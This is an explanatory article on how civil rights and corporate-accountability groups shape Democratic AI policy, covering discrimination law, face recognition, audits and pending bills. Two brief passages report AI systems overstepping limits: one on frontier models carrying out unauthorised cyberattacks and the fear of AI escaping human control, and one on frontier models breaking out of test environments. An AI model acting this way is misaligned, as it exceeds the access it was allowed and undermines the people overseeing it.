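# Civil rights and AI ethics groups in the Democratic coalition on AI policy

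## The groups and their place among Democrats

Civil rights organisations, consumer advocates and research institutes critical of the technology industry are one of the camps competing to shape Democratic policy on artificial intelligence in the United States. They want binding laws that prohibit automated systems from treating people unfairly in hiring, housing or lending, limit surveillance, and curb the power of the companies that build AI. Many worked on these questions well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when "AI" in a policy debate usually meant a scoring tool or a face recognition system. The best known are the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Public Citizen and the AI Now Institute.

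Civil rights groups came to AI from anti-discrimination law, and they focus first on the people harmed by automated decisions. Corporate accountability groups came to it from consumer protection, antitrust and criticism of the technology industry, and they focus first on the company that owns the system. The two usually support the same bills. They would disagree about a hiring tool that passed every fairness test, because passing would resolve much of the civil rights groups' complaint but would not address the accountability groups' concerns about the company.

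### The civil rights wing

The union leader A. Philip Randolph, Roy Wilkins of the NAACP and the Jewish community organiser Arnold Aronson founded the Leadership Conference in 1950, and it later coordinated the lobbying for the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In a letter to House Democrats in July, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) put its membership at more than 240 national organisations. Its board shows who has to agree before it takes a position. Six of the 36 board members on the letterhead lead unions, including the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). Others lead the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. This mix helps explain why the coalition asks for money to retrain workers as well as for software to be tested for bias.

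The coalition works mainly through joint letters, testimony and meetings with congressional staff. Its Center for Civil Rights and Technology, which opened in 2023, also produces polls and research reports. One member, the Lawyers' Committee, which attorneys set up in 1963 at President Kennedy's request, goes to court, and in 2023 it published a model federal bill on discrimination by algorithms. Another member, the NAACP, founded in 1909, has branches that can take up local grievances. In 2025 the NAACP gave notice that it would sue Elon Musk's company xAI over pollution from the gas turbines at its Memphis data centre.

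### The corporate accountability wing

Ralph Nader founded Public Citizen in 1971 as a consumer lobby. It still uses his methods of petitioning regulators, suing them when they stall and drafting laws for legislators to copy. Its early AI work concerned elections. In 2023 it asked the Federal Election Commission to apply its rule on fraudulent misrepresentation to deepfakes (fabricated audio or video of real people), and it wrote a model bill on the same subject for the states.

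AI Now is younger and much smaller. The researchers Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it in 2017 at New York University, and it is now independent. It publishes long reports on the whole industry, testifies, and advises regulators and campaigners. In its 2023 report, it described AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech", a claim it repeated and expanded in 2025. On this view, whether ChatGPT is useful matters less than whether OpenAI's power, which is tied to Microsoft's, is good for society.

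Several other organisations have narrower roles than these two. Demand Progress runs online campaigns and lobbies Congress. Accountable Tech, founded in 2020, first campaigned against the large social media platforms. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, studies what automated systems do in workplaces and public services.

The division between the wings is loose. Public Citizen, Demand Progress's lobbying arm and Data & Society were among the 30 signatories of the July letter from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. AI Now and Accountable Tech did not sign, but that is weak evidence of disagreement, since groups miss joint letters for mundane reasons as well as principled ones.

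### Why they count as part of a Democratic coalition

None of these groups belongs to the party. Several are charities, which federal tax law bars from endorsing candidates, and they call themselves nonpartisan. The unions on the Leadership Conference's board do endorse candidates, mostly Democrats, and the party depends on the constituencies the coalition represents. The coalition sent copies of its July letter to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, and to the chairs of the Black, Hispanic and Asian Pacific American caucuses. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who now run AI Now, also both advised the Federal Trade Commission when Lina Khan chaired it under President Biden.

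They also work with Republicans, mainly to oppose preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A federal AI statute can preempt state law by setting a floor, which displaces weaker state rules but lets states go further, or a ceiling, which stops states from going further. Because Congress has passed little and the states a good deal, a ceiling would undo most of what these groups have won. In 2025 they sided with Republican governors and attorneys general against the moratorium, a proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

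Some in Washington expect that partnership to grow. *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, an industry-friendly think tank, describes a possible alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to restrain the large technology companies and slow AI development. It contrasts this alliance with a coalition of pragmatists from both parties who want faster adoption. The first alliance would suit the corporate accountability wing better than the civil rights wing, because few Republicans who dislike Big Tech also want new anti-discrimination duties for employers and landlords.

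### The other Democratic camps

Abundance is the view that Democrats should remove the rules and procedures that make housing, energy and infrastructure slow and costly to build. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's 2025 book gave it its name and much of its following. Applied to AI, it favours quicker permits for power lines and data centres, which suits Democrats who want the party to be seen as friendly to innovation. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona is one of these Democrats. *Democrats pivot on AI*, a libertarian commentary from the Reason Foundation, describes his plan as a move away from regulating models and towards taxing large AI companies to pay for apprenticeships, support for displaced workers and better grids.

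The frontier-safety groups, by contrast, believe policy should prioritize the catastrophic harms that frontier models might cause. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Both critics and supporters can call this view the frontier-risk framing. The groups ask for safety testing, outside audits, reports of dangerous incidents and, increasingly, a power to shut systems down.

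Events have pushed that second camp towards the centre of the party. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) opens its account of Democratic plans with frontier models that have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and the fear that AI might escape human control. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party's leadership, has moved the same way. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* treats AI's automation of AI research as a global threat that Congress must address quickly.

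The economic populists around Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren are harder to place, because they overlap with nearly everyone except the abundance camp. In May, Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* (2026) named five of them: Sanders, Warren, Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, and Graham Platner, then a Senate candidate in Maine. According to the newsletter, they differ from party centrists by openly attacking data centres and the AI industry's political money. Warren's long campaign to break up the big technology companies is close to AI Now's programme, and the populists' talk of lost jobs puts them close to the unions on the Leadership Conference's board. Sanders also wants the United States to work with China on AI safety, which is a frontier-safety cause.

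Their remedies differ from those of the civil rights groups. Sanders has called for a halt to new data centres, which Khanna does not support, and for a public fund that would hold half of each major AI firm, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Warren has proposed taxes on AI companies and data centres. These measures would do little for a tenant wrongly rejected by a screening program. The civil rights groups' tools, such as bias audits (tests of whether a system's results differ between protected groups) and lawsuits by the people harmed, address that tenant's problem directly but would not change who owns the industry.

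Frontier-safety groups sometimes side with the civil rights and AI ethics groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which focuses on AI safety, signed the July letter. A month earlier it had joined the AFL-CIO and the ACLU in opposing a bipartisan draft bill that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. The two camps disagree mostly about priorities and about whose account of the danger a bill should be based on.

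### From the Biden measures to their repeal

The groups had their first success in the White House. In October 2022 Biden's Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding document that set out five principles. Systems should be safe and effective, they should not discriminate, and they should protect people's data. People should know when a system is evaluating them and why, and they should be able to reach a human instead. Civil rights groups and academic critics had used much of this language for years.

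Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further and tried to satisfy two camps. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, which was a frontier-safety demand, and gave federal agencies instructions on algorithmic discrimination in housing, public benefits and criminal justice. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued rules for the government's own systems. Agencies that used AI in decisions affecting people's rights had to assess it for unequal treatment and monitor it, or stop using it. These rules were the closest civil rights groups had come to enforceable federal policy, though they affected private companies mainly as suppliers to the government.

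Separately, in Congress, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine private "insight forums" on AI in the autumn of 2023. Maya Wiley, the president of the Leadership Conference, attended the first, as did Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. In May 2024 the four senators published a policy roadmap. Its most definite proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. On discrimination, privacy and jobs, it mostly encouraged committees to consider legislation.

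AI Now, Accountable Tech and other organisations answered the roadmap the same month with a "shadow report". They argued that months of closed meetings had produced a plan that favoured industry and delayed protecting the public, although civil society groups had already worked out proposals that Congress could take up. Wiley and several union leaders had attended the meetings, so the complaint was less about exclusion than about how little they had gained by attending. Lawfare, a legal publication not involved in the dispute, later called the roadmap "more of a starting point for further discussions", which supports at least the complaint about delay.

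That December, a bipartisan House task force led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The Computing Research Association, which gives those counts in *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), found the report similar to the Senate roadmap. Neither document led to a comprehensive law.

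On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, which had lasted less than fifteen months. He soon issued another order whose stated aim was to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The blueprint had never had legal force. This record seems to explain why the groups now insist on statutes, and on rights that people can enforce in court without waiting for a sympathetic administration.

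### The new majority and the House commission

The groups' prospects changed in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the party might end up with 56 senators. That would still leave Democrats four short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need, and any bill would also require Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

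Hashim judges that AI was not the reason for the Democrats' midterm victory, apart from some local races and more than 30 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres. *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the party still plans many bills on AI systems and data centres, after a Republican Congress that declined to pass restrictions. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts reads the midterm vote as support for guardrails and argues that the party cannot wait for the 2028 election to deliver.

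The order of the bills is less settled, and the civil rights groups have some reason to worry about it. Hashim expects an early law to set tough safety standards and require testing of the most powerful models, and he mentions strict liability for developers and halts to data centre construction as further possibilities. He does not mention discrimination, though that may reflect his publication's main focus on advanced AI as much as the party's plans.

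The groups' main way to influence those plans has been through the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Jeffries launched it on 9 December 2025, with Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina as co-chairs. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025) describes its task as developing policy expertise "in partnership with the innovation community", other stakeholders and the relevant committees. The Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) wrote to the commission in March, and the Leadership Conference and its allies wrote in July.

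Critics on the left distrust the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Goldstein (2026), in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*, reviewed campaign finance records and found that the commission's five members had received outsized support from political action committees, executives and investors linked to AI. Such donations show who wants the members' goodwill, but they are weaker evidence of what the members will do. In its only public position on a major bill, the commission did what labour and civil liberties groups wanted. Its June *STATEMENT* (2026) rejected the bipartisan draft from Trahan and Obernolte, which included three years of preemption, because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". However, rejecting someone else's draft is easier than writing one that donors dislike.

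Lieu told Roll Call in June that the commission would have a framework ready for Jeffries by the end of the year. None had been published by 5 December. On 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the fourth-ranking post in their leadership. He is also drafting his own bill on the testing, auditing and disclosure of AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He opposes a federal standard that acts as a ceiling on state law, but he accepts preemption in principle once Congress has set a reasonable standard. The Leadership Conference had asked his commission for a bill with no preemption language.

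## The civil rights case: discrimination and surveillance

In its July letter to the House Democratic commission, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asks for civil rights protections to be the foundation of any comprehensive AI law, a request that goes well beyond the absence of preemption. It argues that automated systems already shape decisions about jobs, homes, loans and public benefits, and often treat Black, Latino and disabled people worse. The people harmed can rarely show that anyone meant to harm them, so a law that bans only intentional discrimination would miss most cases.

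### How a system comes to discriminate

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system gives a legally protected group worse treatment or outcomes, whether or not anyone intends it. The coalition lists six ways this can happen, three of which start with the data. A developer may train a system on too few examples of some group, as when face recognition software is trained mostly on white faces. The data may be plentiful but reflect past discrimination, so a home-valuation model keeps undervaluing neighbourhoods where banks once refused to lend. Or people may label the data in a biased way, for instance by marking as "qualified" only the applicants who resemble past hires at a mostly white company.

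The other three come from design and use. A developer can give too much weight to a quality that is desirable but not essential for a job, so the system rejects people who could do it. Predictive policing software can create a feedback loop in which police go where the software predicts crime, record more crime because they are there, and feed those records back into the software. A system can also fail outside the setting its developers built it for. The coalition's example is a power grid management program trained on data from cities and then used in the countryside. This reliability problem becomes discrimination in the legal sense only if the failures disproportionately affect a protected group.

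*When Machines Discriminate* (Bains 2026), a paper for the Leadership Conference, describes how SafeRent's tenant-screening software led to the rejection of Mary Louis, a Black woman with 16 years of perfect rent payments and a federal housing voucher. According to her lawsuit, the software failed to account properly for vouchers, although housing authorities pay about 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. It also relied heavily on credit scores. Black and Hispanic renters hold a disproportionate share of vouchers and have lower average credit scores, so both choices hurt them most. SafeRent argued that it only supplied scores and that landlords made the decisions, but a federal judge rejected that defence. The company then settled for almost $2.3 million and agreed to outside validation of its future scores, so no court ruled on whether the scoring was unlawful.

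### Disparate impact, step by step

Louis's suit relied on disparate impact, a doctrine that can make a neutral-looking practice unlawful because of its unequal effects, even without proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. The company, based in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and two aptitude tests for all but its lowest jobs. These requirements were unrelated to the work and excluded Black applicants at much higher rates. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991.

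First, the plaintiff must show that a practice has a significantly worse effect on a protected group. In a hiring case, this means comparing the people selected with the qualified people available, rather than the whole population. The defendant must then prove that the practice serves a legitimate need, such as testing a skill the job requires. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet the same need.

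Suppose an employer's screening tool passes 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 70 of 200 from group B. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, and dividing the second by the first gives an impact ratio of 0.70. Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a guideline that treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of unequal effect. The tool would have met that threshold if it had passed ten more applicants from group B.

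The ratio alone proves little, partly because it doesn't reflect the number of applicants. If a tool treated the two groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large fewer than one time in 300, well below the 5% threshold that courts typically use. With only 20 applicants in each group, 10 passes against 7 would give the same ratio of 0.70, but chance would produce a gap that large about two times in five. A ratio above 0.80 can also mislead. If an employer passes 1,000 of 2,000 applicants from one group and 900 of 2,000 from the other, the ratio is 0.90, yet chance is even less likely to produce that gap than the one in the first example.

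Even a gap that chance cannot explain does not settle the case. The employer might show that the tool measures something the job requires. The plaintiff might then find another tool that picks equally good workers while passing 100 people from one group and 90 from the other. Bains argues that such alternatives are common, because developers can usually build several equally accurate models for the same prediction.

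The doctrine is hard to apply when the fairer model is slightly less accurate. After complaints from advocates, the online lender Upstart let a civil rights law firm examine its lending model. The firm found no stand-ins for race, but it found that the model approved Black applicants at lower rates, and it identified changes that would narrow the gap. Upstart refused those changes because they would make its predictions of default less accurate. The firm judged the loss too small to matter in practice and expected a court to agree. The least settled part of the doctrine as applied to AI is how much accuracy a company must give up, and this matters more to a lender than the four-fifths rule.

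### The administration's campaign against the doctrine

In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allowed. The regulator of national banks removed disparate impact from its guidance and paused fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*. On 10 December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed the standard from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal money. The Transportation and Interior departments made similar changes, and the housing department proposed to drop its own disparate impact rules, according to a tracker from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

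The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then did the same for lending in a final rule reported in April (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). In July the health department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules without first seeking public comment (LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*).

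These moves affect some claims more than others. Employees can still sue over disparate impact because the doctrine is in the employment statute itself, and tenants can because the Supreme Court upheld it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. But since 2001 only the federal government has been able to enforce the disparate impact rules under Title VI, so when an agency repeals them, nobody else can bring the claim.

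Bains, a civil rights lawyer who worked in the Biden White House, argues that the president's order makes three legal errors. The order treats any difference in outcomes as nearly enough to prove discrimination, but plaintiffs must show a significant gap and defendants can justify it. It equates the doctrine with racial balancing, although employment law expressly bans quotas. It also calls the doctrine unconstitutional, although the Supreme Court heard constitutional objections in the 2015 housing case and upheld the doctrine.

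Bains is right on the first point, but the second is weaker because an employer afraid of a lawsuit may change its results without going through the three steps. New Haven did this when it discarded a firefighters' promotion exam after no Black candidate scored high enough. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who passed. The constitutional precedents support Bains, but the Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions makes them less reliable for predicting how the current justices would rule.

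### The remedies

In September 2025, The Leadership Conference (2025) asked a House subcommittee for assessments of AI systems, transparency, a way to seek redress, privacy protections and independent audits. The July 2026 list is more specific. It would write disparate impact into AI law, both for companies that build AI systems and for those that use them, and require bias testing, with independent audits, in housing, employment, credit, education, insurance, health care and public benefits.

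The coalition wants enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general, along with a private right of action, which lets harmed individuals sue without waiting for an agency. States have shown that they will act. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over claims that its AI disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers. Businesses object most to the private right of action because they fear large class actions over technical violations.

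The coalition also wants companies to collect less personal data and keep it for less time. This can make bias audits harder, because an auditor cannot compare outcomes by race without knowing applicants' race. A good statute would have to let companies keep such data for testing but bar them from using it in decisions.

### Face recognition and surveillance

When police use face recognition, software compares a photograph of a suspect with a database and returns possible matches. An officer is then supposed to look for other evidence. ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance* counts at least 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after relying on a false match. In June 2026 the trade publication Biometric Update identified a fifteenth, Robert Dillon of Florida, in *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The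 Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower count of at least nine documented cases by March 2026. These counts are minimums, because a case has to become public before anyone can count it. They also can't be used to calculate an error rate, since nobody knows how many searches led police to the right person.

Some of the harm is severe. In July 2025, after a facial recognition mistake, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026). In Nevada, the ACLU and the Innocence Project have joined the case of Jason Killinger, whom Reno police arrested after a casino's facial recognition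 system matched his face (Burt, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, 2026).

Most of the known victims are Black, and the ACLU blames biased algorithms. The evidence for that was strong in 2019, when federal testers examined 189 algorithms and found more false matches for Black and East Asian faces. But Biometric Update notes that the best-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups, and Dillon is white. The argument that careless policing is to blame has held up better, and a more accurate algorithm would not make officers check alibis. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the errors to people as much as to machines. Similarly, the Institute for Justice (2026) found that machine errors accounted for only about a third of the mistakes in the licence plate camera cases it identified.

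Immigration enforcement has extended the technology to people who are not suspected of a specific crime. Since 2025, immigration officers have used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people and check their faces against government databases. An internal document made public in October 2025 indicated that people could not refuse a scan and that the government would keep the images, including those of citizens, for 15 years.

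The ACLU and several allies want police to stop using face recognition altogether, and they have backed a bill to suspend federal agencies' use of it until Congress authorises it. They have had more success with narrower rules. In a 2024 settlement with the ACLU, Detroit agreed not to arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. The city's face recognition searches have since fallen 91% from their 2023 level, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

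Courts may be moving the same way. In November a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective over a false face recognition match, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling came at an early stage and does not bind other courts. According to the complaint, described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the police department's policy already treated matches only as leads. If so, the policy did not protect Osorio, which supports the groups' view that people need rules they can enforce themselves.

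### Their positions on the main bills

Civil rights groups had sought a national privacy law for years, but they turned against the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 after it lost its civil rights provisions. The first draft, from a Democratic senator and a Republican House committee chair, barred companies from using personal data to discriminate and required large companies to assess their algorithms. In June, House Republicans released a version without those provisions. The committee cancelled its vote later that month, mainly because Republican leaders disliked the bill for other reasons.

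The AI Civil Rights Act comes closest to the groups' own programme. It would prohibit discriminatory AI tools and require independent audits, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025), whose president joined Maya Wiley and the sponsors to launch it. Government Executive (2025) reported that the bill could also give people the option of a human decision-maker and that the FTC would enforce its oversight rules. The first version, introduced in September 2024, died in committee. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced the bill on 2 December 2025. All five Senate sponsors listed in LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) are Democrats. If the bill does not pass before January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

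Colorado went further than the federal government but later retreated. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to manage risks, assess their systems' effects and take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. The groups saw the law as a model with gaps. Bains cites it among the state laws aimed at AI with discriminatory effects, but only the state attorney general could enforce it, so it lacked the private right of action the groups wanted.

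The act never took effect. Legislators delayed it twice, and xAI sued in April 2026 with the Justice Department's support, according to Crowell & Moring's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The department argued that the act compelled speech and forced companies to consider race and sex, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. A court put enforcement on hold that month.

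On 14 May Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and instead applies the state's existing anti-discrimination laws to automated decisions (DLA Piper, 2026). Companies must still disclose and document their use of automated systems in important decisions. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though xAI's suit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC describes the original act as a prime target of the Trump administration and notes that Polis had supported the federal moratorium.

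In September 2026 the groups were defending older laws. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act is mainly a cryptocurrency bill, but section 10509 would let financial firms get exemptions from regulation for AI test projects. Common Cause and others (2026), including the Leadership Conference, told Senate leaders that they could not support that section. They warned that a firm could be protected from enforcement even if it unlawfully denied mortgages to Black applicants, or could be allowed not to collect the racial data that would reveal the discrimination. The public might never find out, because the required reports to Congress could not name the firms. The signatories also cited recent cases of frontier models breaking out of test environments, an argument that frontier-safety groups make more often.

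### The critics and New York's audit law

Critics of these laws call them vague, expensive and redundant. Many in the technology industry warned that Colorado's original act would drive companies away from the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The act never took effect, so the warning is untested. The best evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants, but it does not require the tool to pass the audit.

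The early record was poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for audits and notices, and they found 18 audits and 13 notices. The missing audits did not prove that employers were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Two employers could use the same software and only one of them need an audit. Critics who complain of vagueness are right on this point, although the vagueness mostly helped employers.

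The audits were also less informative than they seemed. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025), by a team that included ACLU staff, collected 116 of them and found that 53% reported at least one ratio below 0.80 and 83% were missing data on the race or sex of some applicants. One auditor had generated random scores for invented applicants, so the results didn't show how the tool treated real ones.

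The missing data can change the result. In the example above, suppose the tool also screened 50 people who did not state their group. If all 50 were in group B and failed, that group's selection rate would be 70 out of 250, and the ratio would fall from 0.70 to 0.56. If they had all passed instead, the ratio would be 0.96. By this method, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might have been below 0.80. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28%.

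In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. Three-quarters of test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the right agency. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. These findings support the groups' demand for stronger enforcement, but give little reason to think that audits alone reduce discrimination.

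The complaint that new laws duplicate old ones is partly right, since existing law already covers biased hiring tools. Derek Mobley sued the hiring-software company Workday after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its platform. In 2024, a judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims go ahead. Yet the court had to order Workday in July 2025 to list the employers that had used its AI features to score or screen applicants. Most rejected applicants will never get that far in court. Their main problem is finding out that a tool assessed them and how it treats people like them. A disclosure rule could fix that without a new definition of discrimination.

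## The corporate power case against abundance and frontier-risk framing

A disclosure rule would help a rejected job applicant, but it would leave the companies behind the software as powerful as before. Corporate accountability groups are concerned about that power, and they oppose both the abundance and frontier-safety camps because they believe that building data centres faster and warning about all-powerful AI both strengthen a handful of large companies.

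### AI Now's programme

The AI Now Institute made the fullest version of this case in its June 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, which argues that AI policy is "a fight about power, not progress". According to AI Now, companies present AI's current path as inevitable, so the public discusses how to adapt to it and never whether to accept it.

AI Now's most ambitious remedy is structural separation, which would stop one company from operating at several levels of the industry. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the computing power that AI developers need and also build models or invest in the developers. A cloud company can therefore favour its own model over a customer's. AI Now would bar cloud companies from selling general-purpose models, make the largest technology firms give up their cloud businesses, and stop chip designers from investing in AI developers.

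One difficulty is that young AI companies get much of their money from the firms AI Now wants to exclude. In its search monopoly case against Google, the Justice Department first proposed making Google give up its AI investments, but it dropped the idea in March 2025 after Anthropic, in which Google holds a stake, objected.

AI Now also wants companies that train models on unlawfully obtained data to delete both the models and the data. The FTC has already ordered this in several cases, including one against Everalbum, a photo storage app that used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Frontier models cost far more to build than Everalbum's software did, which makes deletion a stronger deterrent but may also make courts reluctant to order it.

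AI Now also wants independent testing at every stage from training to use, because it does not trust companies to evaluate themselves. It would keep general-purpose models out of power grids, nuclear facilities and military systems until they pass the tests that safety engineers apply to other equipment. It would halt large new data centres until states protect neighbours and electricity customers, and require operators to report their energy and water use quarterly.

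The report criticizes AI Now's own allies, arguing that the best-known warnings about AI concern "technically framed bias or existential risks", which often have little to do with people's material lives. AI Now would rather campaign on electricity bills, wages, and prices that companies set using personal data. It also prefers outright bans to bias audits, because it thinks audits have tended to help the largest companies and work only when regulators have enough staff. Its proposed bans cover emotion detection, social scoring, and the use of AI to deny health insurance claims.

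This is a real departure from the Leadership Conference's programme, which relies on disparate impact and audits. New York's poor experience with audits supports AI Now's position. But the gap is narrower than the phrase "technically framed bias" suggests. Mary Louis's lawsuit was about bias in a scoring formula, but she sued because she could not rent an apartment, which is as material a concern as an electricity bill. AI Now's report also praises an agreement between a Pennsylvania public workers' union and the state's governor that includes monitoring for disparate impact. The two wings would still disagree about software that denied insurance claims without bias, which AI Now would ban.

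### Public Citizen and the People's AI Action Plan

Public Citizen makes a more traditional consumer protection case. In *From Principles to Policy* (2025), Branch told a House committee that AI was already enabling fraud, discrimination and the sexual exploitation of children. Branch asked for federal minimum standards that states could exceed, and warned that the industry might be in an investment bubble. The following month, Public Citizen published a report on chatbots that imitate friends or romantic partners. The report linked these products to several suicides, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech’s Reckless Release of AI Companion Products Sacrifices Safety for Profit* (2026).

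The corporate power case's main evidence of that power is lobbying data. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26% of the total, worked on AI issues in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. Companies and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of the lobbyist-client pairings they counted.

The figures show how many businesses care about AI, but not how much their lobbying achieved. The count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once, and most of the corporate activity came from outside the software industry. Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge has throttled federal regulation. Yet the Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 that same year, despite heavy industry support. The lobbying seems to have been better at stopping new federal rules than at removing state ones.

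Branch also reported that large technology and electronics companies had spent over $764.5 million on politics in 2024 and 2025, with more than 75% going to Republicans. Elon Musk supplied 46% of the total. If all of his money went to Republicans, only a little over half of the rest did, so Democrats also have reasons to avoid upsetting the industry.

In July 2025, days before Trump released his AI plan, the AI Now Institute, Public Citizen and dozens of other organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan. Despite its name, it stated aims, such as shared prosperity and a sustainable future, and left detailed policy to its members. AI Now listed more than 90 groups as members, including environmental campaigns, the SEIU and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The Leadership Conference was not on the list, although several of its members were.

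### The case against abundance

The accountability groups' argument against abundance starts from the claim that AI companies need so much electricity that they can absorb much of any new supply. Faster permits for power plants and transmission lines therefore help those companies first, and tax breaks for data centres help them further. Households may then pay for grid upgrades through their bills, and people living near the new plants breathe the pollution.

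The public could also bear the cost if the boom collapses. The AI Now Institute wants the federal government to rule out a bailout in advance. It notes that the government has already backed a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres.

Critics also doubt that permits are the main obstacle. When the Biden administration considered fast-tracking data centres, Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen replied that "the barrier to data center development is not permitting". The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* argues that data centres are going up quickly, often against the wishes of people nearby, despite abundance advocates' claim that America has forgotten how to build. Its main example is xAI's Memphis site, which began operating without going through permitting and polluted an area that already had dirty air.

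The Memphis case supports the critics on local safeguards, but it also supports the abundance side. Companies often install their own gas turbines because a grid connection takes too long, and they would have less reason to do so if the grid could expand faster.

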